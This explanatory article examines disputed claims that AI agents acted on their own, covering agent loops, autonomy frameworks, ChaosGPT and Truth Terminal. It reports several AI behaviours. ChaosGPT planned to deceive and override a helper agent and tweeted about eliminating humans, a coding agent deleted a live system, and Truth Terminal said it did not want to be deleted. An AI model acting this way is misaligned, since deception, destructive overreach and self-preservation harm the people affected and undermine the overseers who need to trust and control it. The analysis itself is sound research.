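# Disputed claims that AI agents acted on their own in public, from ChaosGPT and Truth Terminal to 2026

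## What it means to say that an AI agent acted on its own

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it take actions over many steps, such as searching the web, sending a message or posting in public. Since 2023, some people have given agents public accounts, and sometimes money, and have publicly claimed that the agents were acting on their own. The best-known cases include ChaosGPT, whose handler (the person who sets up and runs an agent) gave it the aim of destroying humanity, and Truth Terminal, whose posts helped set off a cryptocurrency craze in 2024. Usually a person had set the aims, picked the posts or kept the passwords, and outsiders then argued about how much of the behavior came from the software and how much from the person.

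These claims are hard to judge partly because people use "autonomous" for several different facts at once. Telling those facts apart takes a little background on how an agent works.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) when it makes mistakes. In fine-tuning, somebody then trains the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as medical images or one person's chat logs. Someone who fine-tunes a model on their own conversations changes how it writes by default without giving it any instructions, and nobody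 can read that change in the model as they could read a written instruction.

A model's output also involves chance, so two runs on the same text can give different results. A handler can get ten different drafts of a post in a minute or so.

Standing instructions, which developers usually call a "system prompt", are a much cheaper way to shape what a model does. The handler writes them in advance, and the program gives them to the model each time it runs. OpenClaw, a program for running a personal agent, keeps some of these instructions in a file called SOUL.md. Its documentation recommends using the file for tone, opinions, humor and limits, and keeping operating rules in a separate file. The starter version, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, tells the model to hold opinions, to try to work things out before asking, and to check before taking public actions that nobody requested. It also invites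 the model to rewrite the file over time, provided it informs the user. The documentation includes a message that a handler can paste in to make the agent rewrite its own SOUL.md with stronger opinions and fewer polite phrases. An agent's instructions can therefore come from the people who wrote the template, the handler, and the model itself.

A language model only produces text, whatever its fine-tuning or instructions. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop, based on feedback from its surroundings. The program sends the model a text with the instructions and whatever has happened so far. The model returns more text, which may name an action, such as a search or a post. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. The loop ends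 when the task is done or when it reaches a limit set by the developer, such as a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model picks the next step, and calls a system a workflow if ordinary code fixes the order of the steps. By that definition, even a bot with lively posts would be a workflow if it wrote one post an hour by a fixed recipe.

A person doesn't have to start each run of an agent. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" setting that runs the model every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login). If someone leaves it on, the agent can post at four in the morning with nobody at the keyboard.

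Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, write the loop down formally, as a pair:

$$\mathcal{A} = (\text{Core}, \mathcal{T})$$

Core is the model and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools it may use. Core takes the transcript $h$ of everything so far and returns an output $y$ and a set of tool calls $(t, x)$, where $t$ is a tool and $x$ is its input. The program runs the calls, appends the results to $h$ and begins again.

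The notation shows three places where a person can intervene. A person can change Core, by fine-tuning the model or swapping in another. A person can add text to $h$, before or during a run. And whoever controls the computer can suppress $y$ before it reaches the outside world, replace it, or rerun the model until it produces a better output. Grigor and colleagues call the person who controls the computer the host, and they treat the host as the main adversary in their security analysis.

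It isn't obvious which part of an AI system is the "agent". Anthropic counts four layers that together produce an agent's behavior: the model, the harness (the program around it), the tools and the environment. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey, the handler of Truth Terminal, admitted to being unsure whether the agent was the model, the ideas in it, or the bot.

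### Five questions in place of one

Engineers have long graded automation on a single scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment through the levels that regulators and carmakers use for self-driving cars. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the role it leaves to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs approval, for example for a risky step. An observer can do little more than watch.

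Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from capability. Developers can make a very capable model ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which does sums in the background all day without supervision, has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

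One scale is not enough for disputed cases, though, because Feng and colleagues grade an agent's design, while a dispute is about a particular event, such as a post or a payment. A handler can build an agent to the observer level and still log in and type a post by hand. The scale also combines things that vary separately, since a person may pick every post without writing a word, or write all the instructions and never look at a post. Asking five questions about each act is more informative.

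1. Who set the aim? The answer may lie in the standing instructions, in the examples that someone used for fine-tuning, or in a request made that morning.
2. Who wrote the words?
3. Who chose among the drafts, if there were several?
4. Who carried out the action, and who held the passwords or keys that made it possible?
5. Who could stop the agent or change it?

Who chose which drafts to post is easy to overlook, but it can matter as much as who wrote the words. Suppose a model produces something startling in 2 percent of its drafts. If the program posts every draft, about one post in fifty will be startling. If the handler reads fifty drafts for each post and picks a startling one when there is one, the share rises to about 64 percent ($1 - 0.98^{50}$). The model wrote every word in both cases, but readers of the second feed would greatly overestimate how often it writes startling things.

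The question about passwords has two parts because the answers often differ. A program can post using a password that its handler also knows, and then the fact that the program posted yesterday is no evidence of who posted today. The same is true of the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet (an account controlled by whoever holds its key).

A person can nearly always stop an agent. If that alone defeated a claim of autonomy, hardly any agent would qualify, and neither would most employees. Getting its aims from someone else doesn't rule out an agent's autonomy either, since aims have to come from somewhere. Grigor and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that an agent is autonomous only in name if its host can override, impersonate or manipulate its outputs. They say this is true of today's "autonomous agents". That test is reasonable when the agent is handling other people's money.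 It is less helpful for working out what happened in a particular incident, because a host who could have interfered may not have.

### One post, three histories

An invented example shows how the answers come apart. Ines runs a bot that posts as a bad-tempered seagull with views on the local harbor. She wrote its standing instructions, which tell it to be rude and to gain followers. A timer wakes the program every half hour, the model reads the latest replies, and it writes something. One night the account accuses a ferry company of dumping oil. The post could have come about in at least three ways:

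| | The program posted unattended | Ines approved a draft | Ines typed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who set the aim? | Ines | Ines | Ines |
| Who wrote the words? | The model | The model | Ines |
| Who chose among drafts? | Nobody; there was one draft | Ines, from twenty | There were no drafts |
| Who carried out the action? | The program | The program, on Ines's approval | Ines |
| Who held the password? | Ines and the program | Ines and the program | Ines and the program |
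| Who could stop or change the bot? | Ines | Ines | Ines |

The agent wrote the unattended post, chose when to publish it and posted it, all without Ines knowing until breakfast. But a human chose the aim and the rude manner, and decided to let the agent run overnight with no check. "It was autonomous" and "a human did it" are therefore both partly true, and people who argue over them may agree on all the facts. Both are also partly true of the approved draft, but the case for Ines's responsibility is much stronger there because she read the accusation and let it go out. Only the typed post settles the matter, because "the bot said it" is false in that case.

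The boundaries between the columns are also gradual. If Ines had added a line to the instructions that afternoon saying that the ferry company dumps oil and that the gull should bring it up that night, the model would still have written the words and the program would still have posted them unattended, but the accusation would have been hers. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) describes human direction as a continuum, from vague guidance such as "be helpful" to dictating the exact text, place and hour.

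### Credit, blame and what outsiders can see

People can give a machine the credit or the blame for something a person did. If the gull's joke goes viral and Ines starts selling mugs, she benefits from saying that the gull thought of it, because a witty machine attracts more attention than a witty person. If the ferry company's lawyers write to her, she benefits from saying the same thing, and it is just as easy to say. Grigor and colleagues report that mistaking a person's acts for an agent's has already cost people money. They say that developers have posed as their own agents for financial gain, and that others have allegedly manipulated an agent's outputs to promote tokens or approve salary payments.

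Blame is harder to assign when the software did act unattended. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix and deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. According to the paper, the agent decided to do this autonomously. Even if the agent chose the method, a person had set the task, and people must have given the agent access broad enough to delete a live system.

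The opposite mistake is to assume that a person is always directing the agent. Anyone who dismisses the unattended post as a stunt by Ines will learn nothing from it about how the model behaves unsupervised, which is what people who worry about losing control of AI systems most want to know.

An outside observer, who sees an agent's public conduct but not its instructions, logs or passwords, usually can't tell which mistake they are making. Zerhoudi and colleagues list what such a person can see of a social network post: the text, the time, the community where it appeared, the votes and the replies. All three of the gull's histories could produce the same visible details.

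Evidence that would separate them may well exist, but several parties hold it, and outsiders mostly have only the handler's word. Ines has the instructions, and perhaps the nineteen drafts she rejected. The company that runs the model may have logs of what went in and what came out. The social network may know whether the post came from a program or a phone. Bollinger and colleagues found the same obstacle when they interviewed 14 specialists about detecting runaway AI systems from open sources. Many of the most telling traces, such as internal logs and a model's activity records, are not public, and outsiders can see less when handlers move an agent from a cloud service to their own machines. Outsiders can observe activity at a pace no human could keep up, but Bollinger and colleagues rate it as weak evidence because it is easy to fake.

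Audiences of the chess-playing "Turk" were in much the same position. The machine, which Wolfgang von Kempelen first showed in 1770, was a life-size figure seated at a cabinet of clockwork. A chess master hidden in the cabinet made the moves. Robert Willis noticed in *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player of Mr. De Kempelen* (1821) that the figure sometimes made 63 moves on one winding of its key and at other times was rewound after three, and he concluded that the clockwork was for show. Edgar Allan Poe, writing in the *Southern Literary Messenger* in 1836, took the uneven timing of the moves as a sign of a hidden person. He also argued, wrongly, that a real chess machine would never lose. The owner's son gave the first full explanation in 1857, three years after a fire destroyed the machine.

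## April 2023: ChaosGPT

ChaosGPT was a copy of Auto-GPT, a free program that turns a language model into an agent. In April 2023 an anonymous handler gave it the aim of destroying humanity, connected it to Twitter and put videos of it running on YouTube. It harmed nobody, but it got a lot of press, and much of the coverage described a machine with plans of its own. Auto-GPT's code and stock instructions were public, so we know fairly precisely how the program worked and where a person was involved.

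### How Auto-GPT worked

Auto-GPT came from Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the software company Significant Gravitas, who uploaded it on March 30, 2023 (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest model, earlier that month.

According to doutv's *Explain Auto GPT*, the program first prompted the user for the agent's name, a description of its role, and up to five goals. The example given was "Entrepreneur-GPT", an agent that ran businesses and whose goals included growing a Twitter account.

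The program then put the answers at the top of a long set of standing instructions. Tebbs (2023), in *AutoGPT's Prompt*, printed a full copy from April 18. Below the role and goals are constraints, advice (finish in as few steps as possible, keep criticizing your own behavior), and a list of 19 commands. The commands let the model search Google, read a web page, write a file, run code, or start a second agent and send it messages. One sentence told the model to make its decisions independently, without seeking help from the user. The model had to answer in a fixed format with two parts, "thoughts" and "command".

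From there the program went round a loop:

1. It sent the model the instructions, some notes on what had happened so far, and a request to choose the next command. In the first round, according to Grootendorst, in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, the notes said only "I was created".
2. The model returned its thoughts, its reasoning, a short plan, a criticism of the plan, and one command.
3. The program picked the command out of that text and ran the matching piece of code.
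4. It stored the model's text and the result of the command as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let a computer find passages with similar meanings.
5. It looked up the stored passages most relevant to the current task, added them to the instructions, and started again.

The storage was necessary because the model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next.

In ordinary use, the program stopped between the second and third steps and waited for a person. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the project's manual, lists the options: type "y" to allow the command, "y" and a number to allow that many commands in a row, "n" to quit, or some feedback for the model. A person approving commands one at a time could read each step before it happened and steer the next one. So the instructions included the line about independent decisions even when a person was approving every command.

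In "continuous mode", the program ran each of the model's commands without pausing for approval. It continued until the model issued the "task complete" command, as sudoapps explained, or until somebody pressed Ctrl+C. The developers recommended against the mode in their manual because the agent might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". On the scale that Feng and colleagues proposed two years later, the user of this mode was an observer.

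### What ChaosGPT did

The handler named the agent and described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. Its five goals were to wipe out humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and become immortal. The handler also turned on continuous mode, in which the program needed no further approval after the handler accepted an initial warning. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* describes the program displaying that warning and the handler typing "y".

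The first video went up on April 5, 2023, according to Know Your Meme, and ran for about 25 minutes. Futurism copied down what the model wrote in its first round:

| Field | What the model wrote, in short |
| --- | --- |
| Thoughts | It needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans |
| Reasoning | Knowing about them would help it plan for chaos, dominance and eventually immortality |
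| Plan | Search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article on the results, then work the weapons into its long-term planning |
| Criticism | It would need help from other GPT agents |

Auto-GPT's format required the model to fill in these fields, so they are output like any other text and may or may not explain why it chose a command. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) nevertheless treated them as a view into the chatbot's internal logic. The fields did affect what the model did next, because the program fed them back to it in later rounds.

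The search turned up a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. The model then proposed tweeting about it "to attract followers who are interested in destructive weapons". Later it started a helper agent running on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker OpenAI model, to do more research on weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. The main model then wrote a plan to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming. When that failed too, the model went back to searching Google itself.

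The Decoder reported a second line of reasoning, in which the agent would need power to get such a weapon, the easiest way to gain power was to manipulate people within the law, and Twitter was the place to do it. The account posted two tweets on April 5. One, about the Tsar Bomba, included the question "what would happen if I got my hands on one?" The other described human beings as destructive and selfish and stated that "we must eliminate them" before they did more harm to the planet.

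When Vice covered the experiment on April 7, the account had 19 followers, and those two tweets were the experiment's only effect on the outside world. The publicity brought a larger audience. Know Your Meme counted over 119,000 views of the video within a week, and over 400 likes for the tweet about eliminating people. On April 9 the account began trying to recruit internet personalities.

The handler opened the Twitter account and connected the program to it, although *Can GPT 4 Prompt Itself?*, a YouTube video from around the same time, credited the agent with creating the account. Auto-GPT users copied the keys for outside services into a settings file by hand, and the commands that Tebbs printed include none for opening an account or tweeting. The handler was probably using a different version or had added a tweet command.

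It isn't certain which model ChaosGPT ran on. The Decoder named GPT-3.5, Futurism linked the project to GPT-4, and a user in the OpenAI forum thread *ChaosGPT* said it was mostly GPT-4. They may all be partly right, since Auto-GPT normally used GPT-4 for its main text and GPT-3.5 for summaries and helpers. But a user without access to GPT-4 could switch the whole program to GPT-3.5 with one option.

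Twitter later banned the account. A user in the forum thread thought the ban was somewhat excessive because the account had posted its secret reasoning publicly.

### The headlines

IFLScience opened its story by regretting to inform readers that "right now, as you read this," an AI program was attempting to destroy humanity. BGR's *AI Bot Tweets Out Plan To 'Eliminate' Humanity* described ChaosGPT as reaching out to other AI to form an alliance against humanity, and attributed Auto-GPT to OpenAI. The other AI was the GPT-3.5 helper that ChaosGPT had started itself, and the helper had declined. The "plan" in the headline was a tweet that listed no steps. Vice's article, despite its title, was much more sober and gave the follower count.

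"Right now" was doubtful too. A user in the forum thread asked, "Who's to say ChaosGPT is even running?" and pointed out that anyone could run Auto-GPT on a laptop and that the agent would stop when the laptop was turned off. Whoever ran the program also had to pay OpenAI for each call to the model, so the agent could run forever only if somebody kept paying. Readers of the news stories could not check whether anybody was paying.

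*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of ways AI could cause disasters, treated ChaosGPT as a warning rather than an immediate danger, because the agent couldn't make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. It also described the project as bypassing the model's safety filters, which makes the job sound harder than it seems to have been. Press accounts of the video describe someone typing a role and a list of goals into a program that anyone could download.

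### What the videos could and couldn't show

Nearly everything outsiders knew about ChaosGPT's internal workings came from videos that its handler chose to publish. The videos were better evidence than the handler's word because viewers could see the goals, the warning, and the loop running, with each command following from the text above it. They could also compare the videos with the public account. The Decoder quoted a passage containing a plan to claim that humanity was "the most destructive and selfish creature on Earth", and a tweet in nearly the same words appeared on the account.

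The model very likely wrote the first tweets. To fake the output, the handler would have had to write pages of text in Auto-GPT's format, when running the real program would have produced similar text for the price of some calls to OpenAI.

But the videos couldn't show what the handler had left out. The handler might have started the program ten times and published the liveliest run, which would exaggerate the agent's menace. The handler could also have cut dull stretches, which probably existed because agents of this kind often got stuck repeating themselves. The handler might even have tried several wordings of the goals to find one that made for good viewing, or changed them between sessions, and each video would still show a real loop running on real goals.

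Viewers couldn't see the code either. According to Know Your Meme, the video's description called ChaosGPT a "modified version" of Auto-GPT. If the changes included instructions to be theatrical, that would cast much more doubt on whether it acted on its own than an added tweet command would.

A handler could also influence the agent through its memory. The manual from later that April describes a tool for loading files into the memory, even while the agent is running. The tool was meant to give the agent useful documents, but a handler could also use it to plant a suggestion, which the model would then receive in its instructions under a heading about "events from your past". ChaosGPT's first run may have predated the tool, but anyone able to modify the program could have done the same thing.

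The evidence is weaker still for the tweets posted after the first video. The handler had the password and could have typed the April 9 appeals to internet personalities, which were likely to attract more attention. The model could also have produced them, since it had already written about recruiting followers. None of this is evidence that the handler interfered.

### How far ChaosGPT acted on its own

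The five questions about who did what have fairly clear answers for the first run. The handler set the aim, and the model wrote the words, as far as anyone can tell. The program ran whatever command the model returned, so nobody chose among drafts while it was running, but the handler chose which recordings the public would see. The program posted using access the handler had given it. The handler could stop the agent at any time, and so could OpenAI, by refusing its calls. Twitter couldn't stop the program, but it did shut the account.

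The headlines were wrong to suggest that an AI had turned against humanity, since a person had told it to. But not everything can be put down to that person, because the steps between the goals and the tweets seem to have been the model's own. This is the strongest reason to take ChaosGPT seriously. The goals didn't mention the Tsar Bomba, starting a helper, or lying to the helper when it objected. In continuous mode, nobody approved those steps. If the handler had been approving each command, they would have had to approve or reject the attempt to deceive the helper.

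The goals may have influenced the agent more than this suggests. A longer version in the forum thread explains each goal in a sentence. According to the first explanation, the AI views humanity as a threat to the planet's well-being. According to the fourth, it plans to control people's emotions "through social media and other communication channels". If the handler typed in those explanations too, the agent was close to following instructions when it turned to Twitter and when it tweeted about harm to the planet. Another user in the thread thought that the agent was making the classic mistakes of a film villain, perhaps because its training text was full of them. In that case, the steps would still be the model's own, but it would have been playing a role that the handler gave it.

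Yet a goal doesn't determine what a model will do with it. *Can GPT 4 Prompt Itself?* also describes a test by Yohei Nakajima, who had written BabyAGI, a simpler program of the same kind. Nakajima told it to make as many paperclips as possible, a joke about a well-known thought experiment in which an AI with that aim uses up the whole world. The output included an objection to a goal only about paperclips, and a note that there were no known safety protocols for preventing an AI apocalypse caused by paperclips.

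## June to September 2024: how Truth Terminal was made and how its posts were chosen

Truth Terminal was the next agent to become famous after ChaosGPT. A model wrote its posts and a person decided which of them the public would see, whereas ChaosGPT's program had turned its model's output into commands without human review. The account's first post on X (formerly Twitter), on June 17, 2024, read "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths", according to Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024). Crude jokes and bleak confessions followed, and within a month a venture capitalist had given the bot a $50,000 grant.

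Truth Terminal's handler, Andy Ayrey, is a designer from New Zealand who has talked often and fairly openly about his part in it. People still described the bot as independent. In October 2024, Squiffs introduced it in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* as an account "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence", and mentioned only near the end that it had human operators.

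### The Infinite Backrooms

Truth Terminal grew out of an earlier project. Anthropic released its Claude 3 models on March 4, 2024, and Ayrey began talking to one of them, Claude 3 Opus, through the company's developer service. Blake Dodge's profile of him in the newsletter Pirate Wires describes him raising subjects such as sex and consciousness and gently pushing the model further until its answers became very strange. This took up his evenings, so he automated it by setting two copies of Claude to talk to each other endlessly. He prompted one copy to dwell on self-awareness and gave the other a prompt then circulating among hobbyists that had it imitate a computer, so the two talked as if over a command line.

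*Truth Terminal*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reconstructs the events, adds that Ayrey's script told both copies they were in a safe place, gave them Ctrl+C as a safeword, and promised that he would step in if things became dangerous, though he never did.

Ayrey first tweeted about the results on March 17 and opened a website for them, Infinite Backrooms, two days later. It eventually held some 9,000 conversations, and he estimated that about a third of them drifted toward Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one, the two Claudes made up a mock religion about "goatse", a shock photograph from the early web of a man stretching his anus. On April 20 Ayrey published a paper about AI-generated religions with Claude 3 Opus as co-author, according to Delphi Digital's *I have galloped into the infinite abyss upon a $GOAT*.

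Nobody dictated the religion to the two Claudes, but Ayrey had primed one of them for that kind of talk. He also noticed the conversation among the others and wrote it up, so a person was already choosing what the public would hear about before Truth Terminal existed.

### Training a copy of Ayrey

Ayrey next planned to fine-tune a model on his own side of the conversations, to make a copy of himself that could keep Claude talking forever. He used the 70-billion-weight version of Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta lets anyone download.

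It went wrong in an interesting way. When someone prepares examples for fine-tuning, the number of times each example appears matters, because a repeated example pulls on the weights again each time. Ayrey told Dodge that a mistake in his code oversampled the exchanges in which something he had typed made Claude refuse. To see how quickly that can take over, suppose that 50 exchanges out of 1,000 ended in a refusal and that the code copied each of those 40 times. The training set would then hold 2,000 refusals and 950 ordinary exchanges, so about two thirds of what the model learned from would be Ayrey at his most provoking. (Those numbers are invented. Dodge's article gives none, but does describe the refusals as the bulk of the data.)

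Ayrey had wanted a model that was curious and reflective like himself, but Truth Terminal behaved like a horny, attention-seeking teenager fond of goatse. In his interview with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), he said that when he first turned it on, it talked like him and wrote that it didn't want him to delete it.

Accounts of the training data disagree. The LessWrong reconstruction says it was about 500 of the most bizarre Backrooms conversations plus Ayrey's paper, while Ayrey told CIP that there was "maybe 500 megabytes" of text. Both can't be right, since 500 megabytes of plain English is about 80 million words, and 500 conversations would have to average 160,000 words each. Spread over 9,000 conversations, it comes to about 9,000 words each, which is plausible, so Ayrey may have used most of the Backrooms. Repeated copies would also increase the total. Accounts of the dates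 are inconsistent too. According to Dodge, Ayrey woke up with the idea one July morning, but the bot had first posted at least two weeks earlier. The LessWrong reconstruction says the model was Llama 3.1, which Meta released on July 23, so the June version must have been an earlier Llama.

Whatever the exact mixture, Truth Terminal's aim came mostly from this training text. Ayrey wrote some of it, Claude wrote much of the rest, and a coding error determined the proportions. Ayrey didn't intend the resulting personality, but it is hard to call the bot unrelated to him when it learned to write from his chat logs.

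### One post, from feed to publication

One of the bot's posts describes a dream in which it was a machine learning model stuck in a loop, trying to learn the board game Go and repeating with every move what it had done in the last three games. It says it woke up relieved and "very grateful to be human". The LessWrong reconstruction reproduces the log behind this post, so readers can trace most of the steps that led to its publication.

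The philosopher Seth Lazar reported in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* (2024) that Truth Terminal received a limited stream of other people's posts, including some replies and private messages, and that Ayrey chose which posts it would reply to.

Ayrey calls the software around the model World Interface. The log shows an imitation of a text terminal, where the model can post by writing "twitter post", the text in quotation marks, and an optional link to a picture. Above the model's turn is a reminder in capital letters that the model sometimes gets stuck on one thread of thought and should always return to Twitter. The model responded with the posting command, followed by the dream.

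The model's instructions warned against getting stuck, and it then wrote a post about being stuck. Read alongside the log, the dream looks more like a riff on that warning than the glimpse of an inner life it seemed to be on X. The instruction didn't ask for a dream or for Go, and the riff is a good one, but people who saw only the post couldn't know where its subject probably came from.

The next stage was choosing among drafts. Ayrey told CIP, "I select branches on this". A branch is one possible continuation of a text. A program can generate several continuations, show them side by side, and let a person pick one and generate several more from there. McDonell (2021) described such an interface for GPT-3, a much earlier OpenAI model, as a tool for writing fiction, and called language models "multiverse generators". Ayrey said he looked for the salient parts and worked his way down "into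 branches of novelty".

Ayrey then chose which of the bot's commands to let through, and the software carried those out. Know Your Meme quotes him admitting in July 2024 that he filtered the bot: "there's no unsupervised posting yet". Marlon Ettinger reported in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion...* that Ayrey had the account's log-in but said he didn't post with it.

Nobody outside can say how many drafts of the dream there were, or whether Ayrey had to look for it.

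### What Ayrey has said about his part

On October 20, 2024, the bot wrote "grouops" for "groups", and some followers decided that only a human would make such a mistake. Ayrey replied that the bot wrote its own tweets, which is the statement people quote most, as The Defiant reported in *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. A model trained on internet text can also misspell words, and Ayrey said the bot's spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter.

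| When | What he said, or what reporters had from him | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | "there's no unsupervised posting yet" | Know Your Meme |
| October 2024 | He has the log-in but doesn't post; he has deleted two posts; he monitors the bot in real time | Ettinger |
| October 2024 | It "writes all of its own tweets. I do not inject messaging into its prompting" | The Defiant |
| October 2024 | It can post what it wants, but he filters out racism and selects which posts it answers | Lazar |
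| Undated, probably late 2024 | "I select branches" | CIP |
| March 2025 | There is material "that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet" | Pirate Wires |
| October 2025 | It cannot tweet without his input, and he tries to pick the draft that best represents its intent | BBC |

Most of these statements are consistent. "It writes all of its own tweets" is about who wrote the words, and "I select branches" is about who chose among the drafts, so both can be true. But someone who heard only the first would probably picture a bot posting whatever it generated, and that was the statement Ayrey gave in October 2024, when traders were asking whether a human was behind the account.

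Ayrey's claim that he didn't inject messages covers less than it seems to. If he selected the posts that the bot answered, he also chose part of its prompt. The reminder about Twitter was in the prompt too, whoever wrote it. Perhaps he meant only that he didn't add promotional lines for the bot to repeat, which may well be true.

Accounts conflict on whether Ayrey approved every post. In July 2024 and again in October 2025, he said in effect that he did. Between those dates, Lazar wrote that the bot had autonomy to post whatever it wanted, and Ettinger wrote that Ayrey had deleted two posts, both showing the goatse image. If Ayrey had approved everything in advance, he should rarely have needed to delete anything. He may have loosened the controls for a while, as the "yet" in his July statement suggests he meant to, or he may have approved the images and later changed his mind.

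The descriptions also differ on how he picked drafts. Working down into "branches of novelty" means looking for the unusual draft, while picking the one that best represents the bot's intent sounds like looking for the most characteristic draft. The two methods would produce very different feeds.

On October 20, a community note, which is a correction that X users write and rate, described Truth Terminal as a "semi-autonomous bot" that wrote its own content, "curated and posted by its human creator" (Birdwatch Archive, 2024). That is a fair summary, but it isn't independent evidence. The note links to two news stories and the Know Your Meme entry, and that entry's evidence for the filtering is Ayrey's own tweet.

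### How far a chooser can steer

How much Ayrey could steer the bot depends on how he chose its posts. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of the bot's drafts praise a certain coin and he looks at 20 drafts for each post. If he wants a post that praises the coin, he will find at least one such draft 64 percent of the time ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) and won't have to write anything himself.

His influence can be measured in bits. If his picking makes a certain kind of post twice as likely as it was among the raw drafts, that counts as one bit, and four times as likely counts as two. A kind of post that becomes rarer gets a negative number. The average over the posts that go out measures the total shift, called the KL divergence, and is never below zero.

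| How he picks from 20 drafts | Posts that praise the coin | Shift, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One at random | 5% | 0 |
| The draft most like the others | Almost none | 0.07 |
| One that praises the coin, if there is one | 64% | 1.9 |

The most he could do with 20 drafts is 4.3 bits ($\log_2 20$), since no text can become more than 20 times likelier to appear just because the model had 20 tries at it. In practice he would get less. Suppose he ranks every possible draft from worst to best by some private taste, and always posts the best of the 20. A draft that beats a fraction $u$ of all drafts will beat the 19 others with probability $u^{19}$, so picking multiplies its chances by $20u^{19}$. For the very best drafts that is close to 20. For a middling one ($u = 0.5$) it is about 1 in 26,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives the average for $n$ drafts,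 which is very nearly exact when the model could write far more than $n$ different things:

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With 20 drafts and natural logarithms this is 2.05, or about 3 bits.

Three bits is very little compared with the information in a typed post. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that printed English carries about one bit per letter, so someone who types 200 letters makes about 200 bits of choices. By this measure, Truth Terminal's model did nearly all the writing, even if Ayrey was very selective. But whether a post praises a coin is a yes-or-no choice, and three bits is enough for an editor who cares only about that to get his way most of the time while the model decides everything else.

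Branching inside a post lets selection influence the text more, because the choices multiply. Picking one of 20 continuations at each of four points allows up to 17 bits of selection, enough to make a particular text 160,000 times likelier. Ayrey described working his way down through branches, which suggests that he chose more than once per text, at least some of the time.

Choosing among drafts can't reliably produce a kind of post that the model rarely writes. If only one draft in a thousand praised the coin, a batch of 20 would include one just 2 percent of the time. Ayrey had the opposite problem in October 2024, when traders were flooding the bot with messages about tokens. "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", he said, according to Squiffs, and added that he would have to rethink how mentions worked. Since picking a different draft could not fix this,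 he changed what the model read, and eventually built a filter to reduce its contact with crypto accounts.

Filtering out racist drafts would cause only a small shift on this scale. If one draft in ten were racist and Ayrey rejected all of them, the shift would be 0.15 bits.

Because Ayrey chose which posts to publish, it is also hard to learn about the model from its feed. The LessWrong reconstruction reports that the account never mentioned goatse, or anything similar, from June 17 to July 4. On July 5 the bot posted that 4chan, a rowdy anonymous forum, would be its main source of information. Three days later it used the word "goatse" in reply to a user who had written about "deep shitposts", and it hardly stopped afterwards. The reconstruction treats this as a case of a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until something triggers it. But Ayrey was filtering the posts, so the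 model may have brought up goatse from its first day, which would be unsurprising given its training, and he may have passed over those drafts for eighteen days. Or a chance remark in its feed may have set it off, as happens with any model that reads its own earlier posts. The public feed would look the same in either case.

If Ayrey did pick the draft that best represented the bot's intent, he was near the second row of the table and steered the bot very little. But dropping the unusual drafts still makes the bot look more consistent than it is, as if one settled character were behind all the posts, and that apparent consistency is what leads people to speak of its intent. Some people who write fiction with branching drafts print the amount of selection beside the text, counting one choice among four as two bits. Readers would have learned more from a figure like that next to each of Truth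 Terminal's posts than from any statement in the list above.

### Andreessen's $50,000

On July 8, 2024, Ayrey posted a picture of the bot's message to him about what it would do with $5 million. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, shared it with the comment "FREE @truth_terminal". The account replied and soon posted that "marc and I are having a conversation about buying me and releasing me".

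Andreessen asked whether a grant would do instead. The bot replied with a budget that listed a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "ai tunings", and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security "in case I get locked up". It also suggested a stipend for its creator, who had been looking after it, and a token that only people with a record of engaging with it could buy. Andreessen agreed to a one-time grant of $50,000 and sent 0.866 bitcoin. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported that the bot's creator had confirmed the payment.

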